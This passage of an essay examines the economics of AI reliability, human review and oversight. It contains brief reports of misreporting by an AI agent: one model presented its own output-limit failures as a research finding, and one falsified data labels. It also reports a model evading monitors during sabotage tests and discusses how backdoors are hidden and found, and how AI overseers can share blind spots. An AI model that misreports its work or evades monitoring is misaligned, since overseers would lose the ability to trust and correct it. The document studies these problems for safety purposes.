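where the integral runs from t to 10t. This number is the same for every tenfold gain.

For example, if 1,000 faults are spread evenly over five tenfold bands of failure rate, from one in 10,000 to one in a billion, each band holds 200 faults and k is about 87.

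| Total uses | Failure rate | Faults removed since the row above | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 115 | – | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,150 | 250 | 750 |
| 1 million | 1 in 11,500 | 200 | 550 |
| 10 million | 1 in 115,000 | 200 | 350 |

By the last row, failures are 1,000 times rarer, but more than a third of the faults remain. Brady and colleagues call this a version of Murphy's law. Testing removes only as many faults as necessary for the system to pass, and a later change in how the system is used can trigger the rest.

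The main evidence for the law comes from Edward Adams, who studied the faults that IBM's customers reported between 1975 and 1980. According to Ladkin, a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 5,000 years of operation. Adams also found that a small proportion of the faults caused most of the failures (Fenton and Neil, 1999, *Software metrics*). An even spread of faults over the bands would explain both findings. In the example, the 200 most active faults cause 90% of the failures before testing starts, and the rarest band also contains 200 faults.

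Such records are scarce because most companies count faults but not uses. Derek Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explains that Adams had usage figures because IBM charged customers for machine time. Even Adams's data fit only approximately. Brady and colleagues found that they matched the even spread for the rarer faults but included fewer common faults than it predicts. The law applies only when a system has had many more tests than it had faults, but far fewer than there are possible inputs.

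### Karpathy's "march of nines"

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described it as a "march of nines" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy*, 2025). A system has one nine if it works 90% of the time, two at 99% and three at 99.9%. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," Karpathy said, and he recalled that Tesla got through two or three of them in about five years.

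Under the k/t law, this is consistent with each gain taking ten times as much testing. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer and requires about 2.3 times k repairs, whether it is the second nine or the fifth. A carmaker whose customers drive more miles every year can get much of the extra testing from their driving, without hiring more engineers.

Karpathy was giving an impression from experience and did not separate repairs from testing, so this is one interpretation of his remark. The repair work also stays constant only if rare faults are as easy to diagnose as common ones, which is doubtful for failures that engineers cannot reproduce.

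### When the assumptions fail

These calculations assume that the way people use the system doesn't change, that someone notices every failure, and that every fix works without side effects. A deployed chatbot doesn't fully meet any of these conditions.

Bishop and Bloomfield show that if a fault has to cause d failures before engineers fix it, the limit becomes N × d/(et). If users report only one failure in 100, d is about 100, and the limit after a million uses rises from one failure in 2,700 uses to about one in 27.

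Faulty fixes increase N. Suppose that each fix, including fixes for newly created faults, has a one-in-five chance of creating another fault. The original 1,000 faults then lead to 1,000/(1 − 0.2) = 1,250 in total, so the long-run limit rises by a quarter. The failure rate can also jump for a while, because a new fault has had no exposure yet. If each fix created one new fault on average, the faults would never run out. Changing a language model's weights affects many behaviours at once, so a fix is probably more likely to create new faults there than in ordinary code.

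New abilities can cause a larger setback. Suppose the product that has had a million uses gains a web browser, which brings 100 new faults. After 10,000 uses of the browser, the limit for browsing is 100/(e × 10,000), or about one failure in 270 uses, which is ten times worse than the limit for the older abilities. Bishop and Bloomfield describe the pattern as a saw-tooth, in which reliability drops whenever people start using the system in a new way and then recovers.

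Changing testers can have a similar effect. Brady and colleagues write from experience that a team usually makes rapid progress and then finds little more, until a different tester takes over and quickly finds several important faults. They recommend that testers work in parallel instead of one after another.

If updates keep adding faults, the failure rate eventually stops falling. A product that gains 50 faults in every million uses settles at about 50 failures per million uses, because at that rate engineers remove faults as fast as updates add them. Brady and colleagues derived this result for harmful mutations in a species, where the failure rate follows k/t plus a constant, and found that it fitted an experiment with 10,000 generations of bacteria. The same arithmetic applies to software that keeps changing.

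Developers can also do better than the k/t law, which describes a team that removes faults one at a time, after each has caused a failure. Retraining can remove a whole family of related faults, including some that have not yet caused a failure. For example, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, a gain of more than two nines in one generation. OpenAI has not published how much exposure that gain required, and the example covers only one behaviour. But it shows that a tenfold gain doesn't have to come from hundreds of separate repairs.

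### Why longer tasks need more reliable steps

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, its errors are independent and it cannot recover from them, it completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes only about 37% of 100-step tasks (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To complete 90% of them, it must get about 99.9% of steps right. Keeping that completion rate on tasks ten times as long requires an error rate per step about ten times lower, so 1,000-step tasks require about 99.99% reliability per step.

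Real agents correct some of their mistakes. If the agent with 99% reliability corrected nine of every ten errors, only one step in 1,000 would leave a lasting error, and it would complete about 90% of the 100-step tasks. Training an agent to recover from errors can therefore help as much as raising its reliability on each step from 99% to 99.9%.

Each run of a long task also tests more steps than a run of a short one. If the extra steps involved only the same faults, and engineers could always tell which step had failed, the k/t law implies that a team would need about as many runs of a long task as of a short one. Each run would still take more computing, and engineers would have to search more steps to find the error. Long tasks also lead agents into situations that short ones never reach, which brings in new faults.

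### What a test with no failures can prove

A model can pass every test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three".

A thousand tests without a failure rule out failure rates above 0.3%, and ruling out rates above one in a million takes three million such tests. These figures apply only to the version of the model tested and the kinds of use in the test. After an update, testing strictly has to start again, although in practice engineers assume that some of the earlier evidence still applies.

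Testing cannot practically show that a system meets very high standards. Ladkin notes that the standard for aircraft software requires the most critical systems to have at most one dangerous failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Research from 1993 that Ladkin cites found that even a rate of one failure in a million hours is impractical to demonstrate by testing alone, unless there is already good reason to believe the system achieves it.

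Chatbot replies are easier to test because a developer can generate millions of them in parallel. Testing an agent on tasks that run for hours is more like testing an aircraft.

### Predicting rare failures from smaller tests

Rare failures matter when a model is widely used. If one reply in a million is harmful, a model that answers a million queries a day will produce about one harmful reply a day. Researchers have recently tried to estimate such rates without running millions of tests.

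*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each query is to produce a harmful reply, instead of recording a single pass or failure. A query that produced a refusal in testing might still have a one-in-1,000 chance of producing something dangerous. The paper uses the ten riskiest queries in a small test to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set will be. It found that if p is the riskiest query's probability of producing a harmful reply, −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

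Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability p = 0.0001 of getting a harmful reply, and the riskiest of 1,000 has p = 0.001. Then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by 0.75 again, −ln p is 3.9 for 100,000 queries, so p ≈ 0.02. A developer could therefore expect one of those 100,000 queries to get a harmful reply one time in 50, although the riskiest query in the test of 1,000 got one only one time in 1,000.

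The researchers tried this on older Claude models, with queries about how to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to give a warning, but too rough to certify that a model is safe. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because checking full replies would have taken far more resources.

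Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made it cheaper to estimate the rate of harmful replies of any wording. They use activation steering to create an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful replies often. They then correct for the steering by giving each reply x a weight:

estimated rate = average of [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x).

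Here P(x) is the probability that the original model writes reply x, Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose that 20% of the unsafe version's replies are harmful, and that the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those harmful replies. The original model's rate of harmful replies is then 0.20/2,000, or one in 10,000. About 100 of 500 replies from the unsafe version would be harmful, whereas 500 replies from the original would probably include none.

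The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It also showed how misleading a single reply can be. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests, but the model gave a harmful answer to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Small changes in wording also mattered. Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering one request for ways to spread xenophobia, but a 19% chance with the most effective of 25 rewordings.

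Both methods weaken the link between reliability and exposure, but only for failures that someone has already thought to look for, so neither would have predicted the goblins. The method of Angell and colleagues also needs access to the model's weights and a reliable automatic judge of harm, and they tested it on small models that answer without reasoning first. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries will resemble those in the test, and they checked their forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries.

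### Three meanings of cost

Whether correction gets more expensive as a system improves depends on which cost is being measured. The total cost is everything a developer spends on testing and repairs. The cost per fault removed is that total divided by the number of repairs, and the cost per use is the total divided by the number of times people use the product.

Suppose that the developer in the earlier example pays $1 to run and check each test and $5,000 for each repair.

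| Total tests reached | Cost of the extra tests | Cost of repairs | Cost per fault removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $0.10 million | $1.25 million | $5,400 |
| 1 million | $0.90 million | $1.00 million | $9,500 |
| 10 million | $9.00 million | $1.00 million | $50,000 |

The last step raises the total cost from $3.25 million to $13.25 million, and removing each fault costs about five times as much as in the previous step. Correction can still become more affordable for the company. If the extra reliability helps the product grow from ten million uses to a billion, the cost per use falls from about 33 cents to 1.3 cents.

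Ordinary use can also replace many of the paid tests. A product with a billion users who each make one request a day handles 100 times as many requests in a day as all the tests in the table combined. This costs the developer almost nothing extra, because people wanted the answers anyway, but the failures affect real users.

Widespread use also helps only with failures that users notice and report. Users will probably complain about a broken link, but they may never find out that a convincing answer about a medicine was wrong. Even after a billion uses, the developer has to pay someone to check the answers to find a fault that nobody reports.

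## Why does human checking cost more as errors become rarer?

As a model improves, a checker reads more correct outputs for each wrong one. If a check costs c and a share e of outputs is wrong, each error caught costs at least

c / e.

If each check costs $2, finding one error costs $100 on average when one output in 50 is wrong and $2,000 when one in 1,000 is. As errors become rarer, a company that checks every output still pays the same total but catches fewer errors.

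The formula gives a minimum because it assumes that checkers catch every error. If they catch only a share d, the cost rises to c/(e × d), so if they miss half the errors, it doubles from $2,000 to $4,000. When errors are rare, checkers also have less reason to look carefully, and even people who are trying to find errors miss a larger share of them.

### Paying people to look

Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the incentive problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". The pay needed to keep reviewers careful rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton's business publication. A company may then reasonably delay a better model, use it without review and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable model that keeps people alert.

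Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, an AI gives a wrong answer with probability e. A worker sees the answer and chooses how much effort, x, to put into checking it. This effort costs the worker k(x) and catches a wrong answer with probability q(x), so the answer that the worker submits is correct with probability

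1 − e × (1 − q(x)).

The employer can't see the effort and pays an amount R for each correct answer. A little more effort raises the worker's expected pay at the rate R × e × q′(x) and raises the cost of effort at the rate k′(x), where the dashes mark rates of change. The worker stops where the two are equal, which gives

R = k′(x) / (e × q′(x)).

R therefore has to grow in proportion to 1/e to keep effort constant. Random spot checks don't help if pay still depends only on whether the submitted answers are correct. More complicated pay rules, such as a large bonus for high overall accuracy, might slow the growth, but Yin and colleagues prove that the necessary pay still rises without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/e for workers who don't mind risk.

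A simpler, invented example gives exact wages. A checker either looks, which takes $2 worth of effort and catches any error, or approves the output without looking. The company can't tell which, so it pays a wage w only if no failure occurs. Looking earns the checker w − c, and not looking earns w with probability 1 − e. The checker looks only if

w − c ≥ (1 − e) × w, which means w ≥ c / e.

When one output in 1,000 is wrong, the company has to offer $2,000 for each check, which takes $2 worth of effort, and a careful checker collects it every time. Catching one error takes 1,000 checks on average, so each error caught costs the company $2 million. No company would pay this, so it would have to motivate checkers another way or go without careful checking.

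The wage is so high because the checker has nothing else to lose. If the company could fine the checker $2,000 for each failure, a wage of $2 would be enough, but few workers could afford the fine. A doctor who might lose a licence has more to lose, which may be one reason some professionals check carefully for ordinary pay.

### Bonuses and planted errors

Paying a bonus for each error caught costs much less. The checker in the example still needs a bonus of c/e, or $2,000, but now earns it only once in 1,000 outputs, so the average pay is $2 per output. However, the employer has to confirm that each reported error is real, and the checker's income becomes very uneven. Someone who checks 100 outputs a day would earn a bonus about once every ten working days and would probably want extra pay for the uncertainty.

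Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer deliberately makes a known share of the AI's answers wrong and pays the worker a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 5% of the items contain planted errors and the bonus is $40, checking is worth 0.05 × $40 = $2 per item to the worker, however rare the real errors are. The table applies these schemes to the example, leaving out the cost of making planted errors and confirming reported ones.

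| How the company pays | Average pay per real output, 1 in 50 wrong | Average pay per real output, 1 in 1,000 wrong | Cost per real error caught, 1 in 50 wrong | Cost per real error caught, 1 in 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 per check, if it can see the effort | $2 | $2 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Wage only when no failure occurs | $100 | $2,000 | $5,000 | $2 million |
| Bonus for each real error caught | $2 | $2 | $100 | $2,000 |
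| Bonus for each planted error caught | $2.11 | $2.11 | $105 | $2,105 |

Planted errors solve the problem of motivation, but the checker still has to read about 1,000 real outputs to find one real error.

Planted errors also work only if checkers can't recognise them without doing the check. An employer can make one by altering a correct answer, which is easy but may look artificial. Reusing a real mistake caught earlier looks more natural, but requires a supply of old mistakes. In tests on survey and protein data, Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chose which items to send to people, cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%. But they used a formula to calculate how hard workers would try, so these savings still need to be tested with real people.

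### When the company settles for less care

A company may also respond by no longer asking for careful work. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who always produces a good result with high effort and does so with probability q with low effort. The lowest wage that makes high effort worthwhile is

w = (c_H − c_L) / (1 − q),

where c_H and c_L are the costs of high and low effort to the worker. This has the same form as c/e, with the extra effort on top and the chance that carelessness shows underneath. The paper assumes that AI makes both kinds of effort easier but helps more with low effort, because a passable result now takes little work while a reliably correct one still takes a lot. The gap between c_H and c_L then widens, and the wage for careful work goes up.

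Suppose a good result is worth $100 to a company, and a worker always produces one with high effort but only 80% of the time with low effort. Before AI, high effort costs the worker $10 and low effort $6. Getting high effort requires a wage of $4/0.2 = $20, which leaves the company $80. A low-effort job would pay $6 and leave the company $74 on average, so the company chooses high effort. AI then lowers the two costs to $9 and $2. High effort now requires a wage of $7/0.2 = $35 and leaves the company $65, while a low-effort job pays $2 and leaves $78 on average, so the company switches to low effort. The worker's pay minus the cost of effort falls from $10 to nothing, and the company's profit falls from $80 to $78. Fahn and colleagues show that workers who can adopt AI on their own may do so even when it leaves both them and the company worse off.

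The result depends on which kind of effort AI makes easier. The paper supports its assumption with studies of work such as writing and customer support, where AI helped weaker workers most. A tool that made careful checking much faster could narrow the gap in effort and reverse the result.

### Missing what rarely appears

People with good incentives can still miss rare errors. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of what they're looking for when it is rare, and they call this the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets people missed. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

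*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people became much more inclined to answer "absent" when targets were rare, by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average is probably too high. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, because most of this feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers of AI output seldom get such immediate feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate their bias. Reviewers can also lose concentration. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people and attributed most misses to drifting attention.

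Adding more checkers may not help if they all share the same bias. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed one, the students missed 51.1% of them, so each was right about such an image 48.9% of the time. If three such students vote independently, the majority is right with probability

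0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511 ≈ 48.4%,

slightly less than one student alone. In the data, too, larger groups missed more at this prevalence.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people who competed for small prizes on a medical labelling app. Two-thirds of the images were the actual work, and 20% of these showed a cancerous cell. The other third were test images, and people saw the correct answer after each one. When 20% of the test images also showed a cancerous cell, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the actual work. When the researchers raised the share in the test images to 50%, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

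Another remedy left the test images unchanged. The researchers asked people for a probability instead of a yes or no, then used their answers on the test images to correct their tendency to guess too low. With 20% of the test images cancerous, groups of nine missed about 9% of cancerous cells this way, compared with 28% for groups of nine that voted yes or no. The corrected answers gave false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells.

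Planted errors could therefore help with attention as well as motivation, because checkers would see errors more often. The evidence is mixed. In an earlier study of seven remedies, summarised in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Finding a cell in an image is also quite different from finding a false claim in a report, so the miss rates may not apply to text.

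### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described much of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including watching for failures. But people are poor at watching for rare events. Operators also lose manual skills they don't use, but still have to take over in the most unusual and difficult situations. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which seldom need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

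*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts the loss of skill into a formula. People gain skill at a rate φ when they deal with AI failures, which happen with probability e, and lose it at a rate γ when they leave the work to the AI. To maintain their skill, they must stay actively engaged in at least a share

h = γ / (φe + γ)

of the work. With invented values of φ = 1 and γ = 0.05, this is 33% when the AI fails one time in ten and 83% when it fails one time in 100. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine cases in ten without decisive help from AI, which would give up most of the time that the AI could save. People also learn from checking correct outputs, which lowers the requirement. It still rises as the AI improves unless correct outputs teach people as much as failures do.

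### Studies of people reviewing AI output

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 scans using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The study shows how strongly advice can mislead experts, but not how they behave when errors are rare, because wrong suggestions were common.

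*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted. At that rate, the $2,000 error in the opening example would cost $6,000 to $8,000 to catch.

Agents are harder to review because they take many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies. People who read a long display of an agent's actions missed small errors with large effects. The researchers then designed a display listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. Faster checking lowers c, though the extra confidence could lead people to stop looking too soon.

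The most direct evidence that people make less effort when AI is better comes from Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment in which recruiters received AI advice of different quality. Those with the lower-quality AI spent more time on the résumés and were less likely to accept its choice automatically. They also learned to work with it better, an effect that came mainly from the more experienced recruiters.

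People can also trust AI too little. Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who did about as well with an AI tool as without it, even though the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight and did not account for the overlap between the information they and the AI were often judging. Paying reviewers to try harder would not correct that mistake.

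### "Some Simple Economics of AGI"

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one employer to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) They claim that AI can take over any task whose results someone can measure, and that growing computing power and recorded knowledge keep making this cheaper. They argue that the cost of verification falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience, and sometimes on a long wait to see how things turn out. If both claims are right, agents will do more and more work that people can't afford to check.

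Catalini and colleagues then argue that the supply of good checkers will shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine junior work, which AI is taking over, and senior experts help train their own replacements by turning what they know into data. AI could check other AI, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two may share blind spots, which the next section discusses.

Finally, the paper argues that a company using unchecked agents keeps the profit while other people bear part of the damage when something goes wrong, so unchecked use can be rational for each company but harmful overall. It concludes that people's capacity to verify, not the supply of intelligence, will limit economic growth. It also treats alignment as ongoing maintenance, because a fixed amount of human oversight will fail to keep AI in line with people's intentions as the amount of unchecked work grows.

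The weakest premise is that verification must stay expensive. People won't read much faster, but better evidence and tools can make each check faster, and a company doesn't have to check every output. The claim about incentives is more convincing because it depends only on a company not paying for all the harm it causes.

### When checking stays affordable

Some checks are so cheap that finding even a rare error costs little. Catalini and colleagues point out that AI first spread in areas where people can judge an output within seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. A one-second look by someone who earns $36 an hour costs one cent, so catching an error that occurs once in 1,000 outputs costs about $10. A glance is enough to spot a hand with six fingers in a picture, but it won't reveal a wrong answer that looks right.

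Checking also costs less when errors are predictable. Suppose that 100,000 outputs contain 100 errors, and that a warning signal, such as the model's low confidence, flags 10,000 outputs that contain 90 of the errors. Checking only those outputs costs $20,000, or about $222 per error, compared with $2,000 per error if every output were checked. Finding the last ten errors would cost another $180,000, or $18,000 each. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found in a fact-checking experiment that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to let the AI decide those cases alone and give people the uncertain ones.

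A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give better warnings of its own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

In other cases, it makes sense to accept rare failures. A check is worth its cost only if

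e × d × L > c,

where L is the average harm from an error. With $2 checks that catch every error, and one output in 1,000 wrong, L has to exceed $2,000. A wrong dose of medicine could easily do that much harm, but a poor restaurant tip could not. Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans reach a similar conclusion in a model that Fong, in *95% Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, summarises: verification is worthwhile when it costs little compared with the possible damage.

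A good model without review can also be safer for customers than a worse model with it. If an older model gets 2% of outputs wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, eight wrong outputs in 1,000 still reach customers. If a newer model gets only one output in 1,000 wrong, only one reaches them even with no review. Qi and Wang (2026) likewise find in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* that the combined results of people and AI keep improving as the AI does, provided that people judge its abilities correctly. If people overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and the combined results can get worse as the model improves over some range of ability.

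But a company that stops checking loses a way to discover faults that customers don't report. It can still learn something about these faults by checking a random sample. If the checkers miss nothing and find no errors in 3,000 sampled outputs, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that fewer than one in 1,000 outputs is wrong. At $2 per check, this costs $6,000 whether the product handles a million outputs or a billion. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong takes 30,000 checks without an error and costs $60,000.

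## How much of the correcting can AI do itself?

AI can already do much of the routine correction work, such as searching for failures, writing corrective training data and monitoring live use. It works best when a benchmark, proof checker or other independent test can verify its results. Without such a test, people have to check the results themselves, which limits how far costs can fall.

### Reviewing answers

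OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to point out problems in code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested it on code containing mistakes language models had made naturally. In 63% of cases, its criticisms were preferred to those written by people, and it caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", although most of that data was not code.

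CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer false ones, so they helped mainly by rejecting false alarms.

### Searching for failures

Engineers can also have one model test another, as in Anthropic's open-source tool Petri. A person writes a short brief naming a behaviour, such as helping with a disguised harmful request. An auditing model generates a new scenario and runs it on the target model, often over several turns. A judge model then scores the worst thing the target did, for example from 1 for a clear refusal to 10 for concrete harmful help. Because the scenarios are new, the target can't have memorised them, but a person still has to think of the behaviour to test.

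Red-teaming is partly automated too. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used its latest attacking models to look for new ways past the safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). It also retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old weaknesses had not returned. The testers came from both inside and outside the company.

When searching takes little effort, checking the results can become the slow part, as has happened in ordinary software security. Anthropic used its model Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in open-source programs. The model reported 23,019 and rated 6,202 of them as serious. At the time of the report, six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had carefully assessed 1,752 of the serious ones. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. The other 4,450 were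 still waiting to be assessed. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) identifies verification, sorting by urgency and patching as the new bottleneck.

### Proposing causes

AI can help diagnose a fault by comparing far more training outputs than people could read. OpenAI's Codex did this after staff noticed the goblins.

Models are less reliable when they have to interpret results on their own. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how six models did on 11 tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help. One task was to run a small pilot experiment. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An engineer who trusted this diagnosis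 would try to fix those models instead of the output limit.

### Writing and testing a correction

The best evidence that AI can write corrections comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to correct in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could build on each other's results. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote the code and data, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks.

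The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

Raising a score from 0.60 to 0.70, for example, closes a quarter of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean over all the benchmarks for a fault. This mean is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, which discouraged narrow fixes. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never had access to, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

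Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher working for eight hours cost $1,200. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' best method was also the top scorer of roughly 150, so luck probably raised its score.

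The check for regressions was weaker than the search for improvements. It rejected a method only if a model clearly got worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The instruction-following test used 200 prompts, so it could miss a drop of about 11 points. All ten winning methods passed the check but lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten is hard to explain by chance. A person looking at all the results together would notice this side effect, which the automatic check missed.

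Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to real development. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote corrective data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a set of Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that same score, so the 65% probably overstates how well the fix would work elsewhere. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

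### Monitoring live use

OpenAI monitors all tool use in its public deployment of Astra for misaligned behaviour, and says this has a "significant compute cost". This cost grows with every task customers run, whereas a test before release has a fixed size.

Machine monitoring costs much less per task than human checking, but the cost of finding each problem still rises as problems become rarer. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks and 0.063% of Astra's received serious flags. If monitoring cost one cent per task, finding one flagged task would cost about $7 with Sol and $16 with Astra. At Astra's rate, monitoring a million tasks a day would cost $10,000 a day and produce about 630 flags, which a person or another model would have to judge.

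A monitor also has to catch a model that tries to evade it. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks without being caught, Astra sometimes succeeded.

### Overseeing a stronger model

Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studies how the chance of successful oversight changes as one model outgrows another. The paper treats oversight as a game and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess. In the standard Elo formula, an overseer with rating O beats a system with rating S with probability

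P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time against an opponent with an equal rating and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. These ratings measure skill at the specific game, not general ability. In the paper's model, a player's rating rises linearly with general ability over a middle range. It is flat below that range, where the player can't do the task, and above it, where more ability no longer helps. Engels tested the approach on a version of Nim, a simple game of taking objects from piles, and then fitted it to four games: the deception game Mafia, a debate, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a war game.

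How well one model can oversee another depends on the type of task as well as the gap in ability between them. A weaker model can oversee a somewhat stronger one if finding a backdoor is easier than hiding one. But if skill at hiding grows faster with ability than skill at finding, the overseer becomes less likely to catch backdoors even when both models improve equally.

Developers could try to bridge a large ability gap in steps, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The invented example in the table assumes that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both models have equal ability, that each point of general ability adds one point to the game rating, and that every step has to succeed.

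| Number of steps | Success over a 400-point ability gap | Success over an 800-point ability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 25% |
| 4 | 52% | 33% |
| 8 | 37% | 27% |

Smaller steps are individually safer, but more steps mean more chances to fail, so an intermediate number of steps is best. Engels derives the best numbers for the paper's model. In this example, even the best number fails 42% of the time over the smaller gap and 67% over the larger one. Sonnet 5's correction of Opus 4.8 was one small step, so it is weak evidence about a long chain.

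The table also assumes that failures at different steps are independent, but AI checkers can share blind spots. Suppose that two checkers each miss a share m of errors, and that ρ measures how strongly their misses are correlated. Both miss the same error with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), only 1% of errors get past both. If ρ = 0.5, 5.5% get past both, so the second checker catches less than half of what the first missed. Using a copy of the same model as the second checker is cheap but probably makes ρ high. In Chen and colleagues' study, Opus 4.8 both wrote the training methods and reviewed them for cheating. A different model, a human reviewer or a test that gives a definite answer would be a more independent check.

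### Proofs for 123 software libraries

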